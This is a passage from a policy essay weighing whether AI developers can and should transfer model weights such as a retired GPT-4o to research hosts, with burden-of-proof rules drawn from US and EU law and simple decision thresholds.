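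OpenAI's continued sale of GPT-4o through the API weakens the safety argument a little, since the company evidently accepted some use outside ChatGPT. But OpenAI can close an API account, whereas it could not withdraw published weights. Transfer to a vetted host would leave less control over use than the API but more than publishing the weights. A research archive, for example, could admit only adults, keep logs and stop a conversation that was going badly.

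Trade secrets may also matter more than the model's age suggests. OpenAI explains in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that ChatGPT's voice and image features use a "similar base model", so publishing GPT-4o might reveal something about products that OpenAI still sells. BlueBeba compares the request to asking for a finished dish without the recipe, but a skilled competitor can learn a lot about a recipe from the dish. Text-only weights might reveal less, although OpenAI would have to separate them from the rest and test the result.

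The argument from cost is weak. BlueBeba points out that OpenAI would no longer need to serve the model after a release. The community's legacy tier would keep the model unchanged, so it would require no spending on training, and daily limits of 50,000 or 200,000 tokens would contain running costs. Campaigners also dispute the 0.1 per cent figure for daily use, because ChatGPT automatically moved users to newer models and free users could not select GPT-4o. If the figure refers to all of the roughly 800 million users the movement mentions, it still means 800,000 people a day. Low demand explains why a company would retire a product, but it does not prevent a transfer.

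OpenAI has not publicly named any law or contract that forbids a transfer. The lawsuits may make it reluctant to distribute the model for fear of liability, but that fear does not legally prevent it from doing so.

On this evidence, transferring GPT-4o to a well-secured research host looks feasible. Public release also looks technically possible, but the petitioners have not answered the concern about vulnerable users. The lack of a technical barrier supports only part of their case, because they have shown that the model could probably run on other machines but not that anyone who downloads it could run it safely. OpenAI has not claimed that it is unable to transfer the model, so it seems more likely to have chosen not to, though it may have good reasons.

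### Preservation for the model's own sake

Some campaigners want to preserve models because the models might be able to suffer. In the petition *A Moral Call for AI Welfare & A Right To Exist*, Zyra exe (2025) argues that nobody can currently rule this out, so companies should stop deleting and shutting down models. Zyra exe rejects "simple open-sourcing" and proposes that vetted non-profits and research institutions run the retired models under strict licences, with the public still able to talk to them over a network.

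*Model welfare and open source*, an online essay, explains why someone concerned about model welfare might oppose public release. If a model can suffer, anyone with its weights could run any number of copies and force them to repeat whatever distresses them. While only a few organisations hold the weights, society could still decide later to protect the model, but once copies have spread, nobody can find them all to protect them.

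A commenter on the essay takes the opposite view, arguing that a company that keeps its weights closed can alter the model, delete it or cut it off from people who care about it. The commenter predicts that people who want to abuse a model will probably lose interest when better ones appear, while those who are fond of it will keep paying to run it. This prediction may be right, but nobody has tested it, and a few determined abusers could run many copies.

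The essay also reports asking Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini whether they wanted their weights published. The questions began with the models' own sentience, and one version included a story about a tortured digital mind. The answers may reflect little more than this framing.

A vetted custodian is the safer choice for anyone unsure which side is right, because a custodian can publish the weights later and nobody can take back a public release. An archive that never runs the model would avoid both deletion and abuse, but it would not satisfy Zyra exe, who wants the models' relationships with people to continue.

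### A procedure for testing the claim

The following steps turn a general "cannot" into something that people can check.

1. **Define the recipient and the purpose.** "The community" is too vague to test. "A university archive where 20 researchers can question the March 2025 version of GPT-4o" identifies the files, the users and roughly how much computing power they need. The developer should say which of the six claims it is making about this case.

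2. **Itemise the dependencies.** The list should include the software, machines, safeguards, staff, permits and contracts that the model relies on now. For each item, the two sides record whether it can move with the model, whether the recipient already has an equivalent, and whether the recipient could buy or build one. An item with no solution is evidence for the developer's claim. A long list of solvable items is evidence about cost.

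3. **Find the nearest precedent.** It should resemble the planned transfer in its model, recipient, purpose and safeguards. For the university archive, Los Alamos is close in that one developer delivered a closed model to one research institution, but the laboratory has far better security. Grok-1 shows that a university could run a model of that size, but nothing about keeping one confidential. The two sides should write down such differences, since these are the points at which the precedent may mislead them.

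4. **Run a trial with a smaller or older model.** The trial should use the same route, approvals, machines and acceptance test as the real transfer. A model that is already public is safest, because nobody loses anything if it leaks. An older private model from the same developer tests more of the developer's own software. If the real model needs several machines, the trial model should too, or the trial will miss faults in the connections between them. Both sides should agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

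5. **Cost the gaps.** Suppose the archive needs six months of an engineer's time at $25,000 a month, a security upgrade for $400,000, and $600,000 a year for machines and staff. Over five years this comes to

   $150,000 + $400,000 + 5 × $600,000 = $3.55 million

About 85 per cent of this invented budget is for running the model after the transfer. If the archive's funders can pay for that, the only cost the developer can still object to is the six months of engineering, and only if its own specialists have to do the work.

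6. **Have an outsider inspect.** The inspector needs to see the dependency list, the relevant contracts and the trial results, and to talk to engineers on both sides without their managers. The inspector should have no financial interest in the outcome, and should sign a confidentiality agreement so that the developer can't withhold the evidence as a trade secret. The published report can leave out the technical details and give a separate finding on each claim the developer made, such as "the model runs on the archive's machines, but the archive has not reached SL3".

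## Who should have to prove that a transfer is feasible and safe

If a university asks for a copy of a model, the developer refuses, and neither side has conclusive evidence, rules about proof determine who loses. These rules matter most when someone has the power to decide the dispute, such as a court, a regulator or an arbitrator named in a contract. The public also applies a rough version of them when it judges whether a company has explained its refusal.

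### Burdens and standards

The party with the burden of producing evidence has to supply enough to make the question worth deciding. If the developer has this burden and claims that its software will not run on the university's machines, it must offer some evidence, such as the logs of a failed trial. If it has none, it loses the point without the university having to reply.

The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker still cannot choose between the two sides after all the evidence is in.

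The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. Most American civil cases use "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50 per cent. Some serious claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but neither standard has an official number. A judge who thinks a transfer has a 70 per cent chance of being safe would allow it under the lowest standard and might well refuse it under the others.

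### Four positions

Many people would first say that the developer should have to prove a transfer infeasible, because the developer has the code, the contracts and its own test results, and the requester has usually seen none of them. American courts consider a similar imbalance when one side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The current Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, lists "the parties' relative access to relevant information" among the factors to consider.

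A developer that has to prove a transfer infeasible may want to refuse it. It can select the evidence that suits it or describe a solvable problem as an obstacle, so it can appear to meet this burden unless an outsider can check the evidence. The burden can also be unfair, since nobody can prove that no host anywhere could run a model. The requester should at least have to name a recipient first. A developer that fails to prove a transfer infeasible has also not shown that it would be safe.

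On a stricter view, the requester must prove that the transfer is safe, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. Wrongly approving a transfer can harm people who had no part in the decision, while a mistaken refusal usually delays a benefit. Drug companies carry a similar burden when they apply to sell a new medicine.

The requester cannot inspect the model. To find out how it behaves without its classifiers, the requester would need the access it is asking for, so a developer could win every dispute by refusing all tests. Making the requester prove that a transfer is feasible and safe is fair only if the developer has to allow testing, on its own machines if necessary.

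The burden of proof could also be split by issue, so that each side carries it for the matters it controls. The developer would carry it for its software, contracts and trade secrets, and the recipient for its security, staff and budget. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) supports this kind of division, although it is about openness rather than proof. It argues that policymakers should separately assess the openness of each component of an AI system, including computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts and the people involved. A developer may have a good reason to withhold its weights but none to withhold the list of software needed to run them.

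Splitting creates a problem of its own, because several convincing answers can add up to an unconvincing whole. If a safe transfer depends on five independent conditions and the parties show that each is 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent

Somebody therefore has to judge the transfer as a whole after judging its parts. The developer and the recipient also share responsibility for some questions, such as whether the developer's classifiers work on the recipient's machines, and a joint trial is the obvious way to settle those.

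Finally, the burden could shift to the developer once the requester shows a credible precedent. This spares the requester from proving again what somebody has already done, and the developer is well placed to explain why its own case is different. However, a precedent may differ from the new case in ways that matter, as a weapons laboratory differs from a university. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid a first transfer, since others could later cite it against them.

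These positions mostly concern different burdens, so they are easier to combine than they look. A developer that says it "cannot" transfer a model should have to produce the facts it holds and persuade the decision-maker that the obstacle is real. The requester should have to persuade the decision-maker that the model would be safe with the named recipient, using tests that the developer must allow. If another developer's transfer has gone well, that precedent should shift only the burden of producing evidence. The developer would then have to point to a relevant difference, but would not lose merely because of the precedent.

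### How existing laws divide the burden

| Rule | Who has to show what | Does it cover model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(2)(B) | The holder of the data shows undue burden or cost; the requester can then show good cause | Possibly as evidence in a lawsuit, not as a model to use |
| GDPR, Article 20(2) | The article does not say who has to prove technical feasibility | No, only personal data |
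| EU Data Act, rules on switching cloud providers | The provider shows that it cannot complete the switch in the normal time | Probably, if the customer has its own right to the weights |
| US essential-facilities cases | The excluded competitor shows that access was feasible | None of the leading cases concerns weights |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission gives its reasons; the developer must give access | Yes, but for inspection only |

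These rules are useful analogies because legislators and judges have had to deal with the same imbalance of information, though none of the rules requires a developer to hand its own model to a new host.

*The Two-Tier Discovery Provision of Rule 26(b)(2)(B)* (Hirt, 2007) describes the rule as a two-tier system for electronic data that one side in a lawsuit wants from the other. A party may at first withhold data from sources it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". If the other side challenges this, the party holding the data has to prove that the sources meet that description. Even if it does, the court can order the data's release if the requester shows good cause, and it can attach conditions.

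Courts have given more weight to a real attempt than to a high cost estimate. In a 2014 Florida case, a power surge had damaged a law firm's server, and an expert had tried in good faith to recover the data. The court accepted that the data the expert could not recover was not reasonably accessible. In a 2011 Arkansas case, a defendant estimated that restoring and reviewing its backup tapes would cost almost $85 million. The court called that figure "absurdly high", but still doubted that the plaintiff could show good cause. If a developer claims that a transfer would cost too much, a failed trial with an older model is better evidence than an estimate.

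Article 20(2) of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data sent directly from one company to another "where technically feasible". It does not specify who has to prove feasibility. Other parts of the GDPR require companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the burden of proof probably falls on the company. The GDPR's introduction adds that companies need not adopt compatible systems for this purpose, so a company can easily claim that a transfer is not feasible. A similar rule for models should specify who has to prove feasibility and how much effort a company must make before it can call a transfer infeasible.

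The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is clearer. It gives cloud customers the right to switch providers, normally within 30 days. A provider that considers this deadline technically unfeasible must justify the delay and set a new date, no more than seven months away. The Act's introduction puts the burden of proof "fully on the provider". A provider that proves its case gets more time but must still complete the switch.

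According to EUR-Lex, the data that customers can take with them under the Act excludes the provider's trade secrets and other assets. Under Article 25, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exemptions for trade secrets must not impede or delay the switch. So a company that trains its own model on rented machines can probably take the weights to another cloud, but a customer who only uses the cloud company's model can't demand a copy.

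The Act also limits what the old provider must do. Under Article 30, a provider that rents out bare infrastructure must take "all reasonable measures in their power" to help the customer get comparable results from the new service, as Hannes Snellman shows. But it need not rebuild the service on its competitor's machines, which it cannot inspect. The legislators also say, in the text on EUR-Lex, that interoperability is rarely a yes-or-no matter and depends on costs and benefits. These points favour splitting the burden of proof, with the developer responsible for the files it sends and the recipient for the machines that receive them.

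### Feasibility in MCI v. AT&T

American antitrust law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers. The US Department of Justice traces this right to a Supreme Court decision of 1919, which the court reaffirmed 85 years later. The essential-facilities doctrine is an exception that some lower courts have recognised. In the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a competitor had to prove four things:

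1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

MCI, a young long-distance telephone company, needed AT&T's local lines and switches to offer two services to businesses. AT&T refused, arguing that the regulator had not authorised MCI to offer them. In December 1973 a court ordered AT&T to connect MCI, and it did. When an appeals court lifted the order in April 1974, AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. The regulator ruled for MCI eight days after the appeal decision, and AT&T provided the connections within ten days.

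After that, AT&T could hardly argue that connection was infeasible. The Seventh Circuit found that MCI had produced enough evidence of technical and economic feasibility, and that nobody had shown a "legitimate business or technical reason" for the refusal. MCI had the burden of persuasion, but AT&T's silence on this point hurt its case. The evidence also included internal AT&T papers that mentioned "buying time" through "delaying tactics". MCI obtained such papers through the lawsuit, but a petitioner who wants a model has no comparable way to read the developer's internal documents.

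MCI lost its claim to another kind of connection, which would have joined its network to AT&T's long-distance lines. Its president had testified that MCI could not duplicate AT&T's local network, but had not said the same of the long-distance lines, and MCI was building long-distance lines of its own. The court judged the two requests separately, so MCI's success on one did not establish its right to the other.

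The case is a weak basis for demanding a model. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine. A company that wanted a developer's weights would also have to show that it could not reasonably build or buy something similar, which would be difficult while several developers sell models of comparable ability. The method of proof still applies to model transfers. The court looked at specific connections, what AT&T had done when required to, and the reasons AT&T gave at the time.

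### Access for a regulator

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing model transfers because its access rules cover the weights themselves. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model either to assess compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing. The Commission does not have to prove beforehand that the model is dangerous.

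The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to examine and change the system's state while testing it. The developer must ensure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. This access lets a public authority check some of a developer's claims without moving the model. It does not make the Commission a new host, and the regulation gives no one else a right to receive a copy.

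### How sure the decision-maker has to be

The right standard of proof depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be the gain from a safe transfer, *L* the loss from an unsafe one, and *p* the probability that the transfer is safe. Both *B* and *L* are measured against leaving the model where it is. The transfer is worth making if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

p × B > (1 − p) × L

Solving for *p* gives

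p > L ÷ (L + B)

| Loss compared with gain | Probability of safety must exceed |
|---|---|
| L = B | 50% |
| L = 5B | 83% |
| L = 10B | 91% |
| L = 50B | 98% |
| L = 1,000B | 99.9% |

If a leak would do as much harm as a safe transfer would do good, the threshold is the ordinary civil standard. If it would do fifty times as much harm, a decision-maker who is 95 per cent sure that the transfer is safe should still refuse. A single standard for all transfers would therefore be too strict for an old, weak model or too lenient for a dangerous one.

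The same arithmetic gives a rough number of safe precedents that a requester needs. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next transfer will be safe as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after *n* safe transfers and no unsafe ones. One precedent gives 67 per cent, which is enough if *L* equals *B*. If *L* is 50 times *B*, the requester needs 50 precedents. The formula assumes that nobody knew anything about the risk beforehand and that the new transfer resembles the old ones, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Thefts can also go unnoticed, so some apparent successes may be failures. Still, one safe precedent does much less to justify transferring a dangerous model than a harmless one, and for a dangerous model most of the evidence has to come from inspections and tests.

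Both sides can exaggerate the stakes. A developer that persuades a regulator that *L* is 50 times *B* rather than 10 times raises the threshold from 91 to 98 per cent without giving any evidence about the recipient. Each party should therefore also have to support its estimate of the stakes. No inspector can reliably tell a 96 per cent chance of safety from a 98 per cent chance, so reducing the possible loss is often more useful than arguing about *p*. If sending a less capable version cuts *L* from 50 to 5 times *B*, the threshold falls from 98 to 83 per cent.

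### The value of waiting

The threshold above treats refusal as final. If the developer keeps the weights, a decision-maker can instead refuse for now, order an inspection and decide later. Suppose that waiting costs a share *w* of the benefit and that the inspection then shows for certain whether the transfer is safe. Waiting is worth

p × (1 − w) × B

because the transfer goes ahead only if it is safe. An immediate transfer beats this only if

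p > L ÷ (L + wB)

If the delay reduces the benefit by 10 per cent, the threshold for transferring immediately rises from 50 to 91 per cent when *L* equals *B*, and from 98 to 99.8 per cent when *L* is 50 times *B*. Real inspections are less reliable, which makes waiting less attractive. If the inspection catches only half of the unsafe transfers, the threshold falls to 83 per cent when *L* equals *B*.

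If the developer deletes the weights during the delay, the whole benefit is lost, so *w* is 1 and the formula returns to the original threshold. A strict burden on the requester is therefore much easier to defend when the weights are safe in an archive. A developer that wants more time should have to preserve the weights until the decision, and a proof of retention could show that it still has them.

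The waiting period also needs a deadline, because a developer that opposes a transfer can always ask for another study. AT&T's papers show how useful delay can be to a company with competitors. The Data Act's seven-month limit is a reasonable example to follow, though inspecting a very capable model might take longer.

### When the evidence is secret

A developer may reply that its proof would reveal trade secrets or help thieves. The European Commission has a procedure for a similar problem. When it accuses a company of breaking the AI Act, the company may see the evidence in the Commission's file, which can include other companies' secrets. The Commission can show the unredacted documents to a few named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the accused company, if necessary only on the Commission's premises. These people may not tell the company what they have read, and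 they must inform the Commission if they take a job with the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation.

The procedure also prevents companies from claiming that everything is confidential. The Commission can require a company to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each omission. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

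A dispute about a transfer could use the same method with the roles changed. The requester would choose outside experts to read the developer's contracts, test results and security reports, while the requester would receive a redacted version. The experts could argue with the developer's engineers about the details, which answers the objection that the requester cannot inspect the evidence. The developer would also find it harder to present a choice as an obstacle. If the developer refused to give the experts access, the decision-maker should treat its claim as unproven.

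The experts may be hard to find. Few people have run a trillion-parameter model, and many of them have presumably worked for a developer recently. When the Commission appoints evaluators, it considers their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to its choice. A standing list of vetted experts, which the regulation allows, would help.

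The experts can test the model on the developer's machines or use an attestable audit, so they don't need to take a copy of the weights. Under the regulation, the Commission can require a developer to switch off logs that record the Commission's access, so that the developer cannot see what the evaluators are testing. But RAND's security levels rely on a record of everyone who opens the weights. An independent party could keep the log and release it only if someone suspected a theft.

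### Three cases

The positions lead to different results depending on who is asking and what happens if the answer is no.

| Position | Retired chat model, requested by the public | Current model, requested by a vetted state laboratory | Failing company's model, requested by a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer proves infeasibility | The developer has to explain any obstacle it claims | The developer has to name what the laboratory lacks | The company may have too few staff left to prove anything |
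| Requester proves safety | Nobody can answer for everyone who might download it | The laboratory can have its security inspected | The buyer can have its security inspected |
| Split by issue | The developer supplies misuse tests; petitioners argue that the results justify release | The developer answers for the software, the laboratory for its machines and staff | Remaining engineers document the model; the buyer answers for the rest |
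| Shift after a precedent | Grok-1 supports feasibility but not safety | o3 at Los Alamos supports feasibility and, in part, security | Moving a similar model supports feasibility but not the buyer's honesty |

For the retired chat model, the petitioners should have to show that public release is safe enough. They can't do this without test results, which only the developer can supply or permit. The standard may not need to be very high if the model is weaker than those already available to download. The main remaining risk would then be harm to vulnerable users, which the GPT-4o campaign has not yet addressed. While the weights still exist, the developer can preserve them, allow the tests and perhaps lend a copy to a vetted archive, so the petitioners lose only time.

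The state laboratory may be unable to show the developer how it protects classified computers, so the developer cannot judge its security any better than a petitioner can judge the developer's model. An inspector with a security clearance could check the laboratory's security and tell the developer only whether it meets the required level. Because leaking a current model could do serious harm, the 98 per cent threshold is more appropriate here than the ordinary civil standard. The laboratory loses little by waiting for the inspection if it can use the model over a network in the meantime. But if its work has to stay on a closed network, it gets no benefit until the transfer, and the model may be out of date by then.

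A developer might also object to how the laboratory wants to use the model, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, but no rule about proving feasibility or safety will resolve that disagreement.

The failing company is different because leaving the model where it is may be the most dangerous choice. Guards and engineers leave when a company can no longer pay them, and creditors may sell the machines with the drives still inside. If the weights would leak with probability *q* in the company's hands, a transfer that also removes the old copy is better than doing nothing if

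p > (1 − q) × L ÷ (L + B)

If *L* is 50 times *B* and the weights have a 20 per cent chance of leaking without a transfer, the required probability that the transfer is safe falls from 98 to 78 per cent. The buyer should not automatically get this lower threshold, because the company could instead delete the weights, which would remove both the risk and the benefit. If deletion is reliable, the threshold returns to 98 per cent. But nobody can prove that the weights have been deleted, and neither a mistaken deletion nor a leak can be undone.

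A court supervising the bankruptcy could avoid a hurried choice by first having the weights moved to a secure escrow custodian. The buyer would then have time to prove that its machines and staff are good enough. The company's engineers should write down how to run the model before they leave, because the court would have nobody to ask afterwards.
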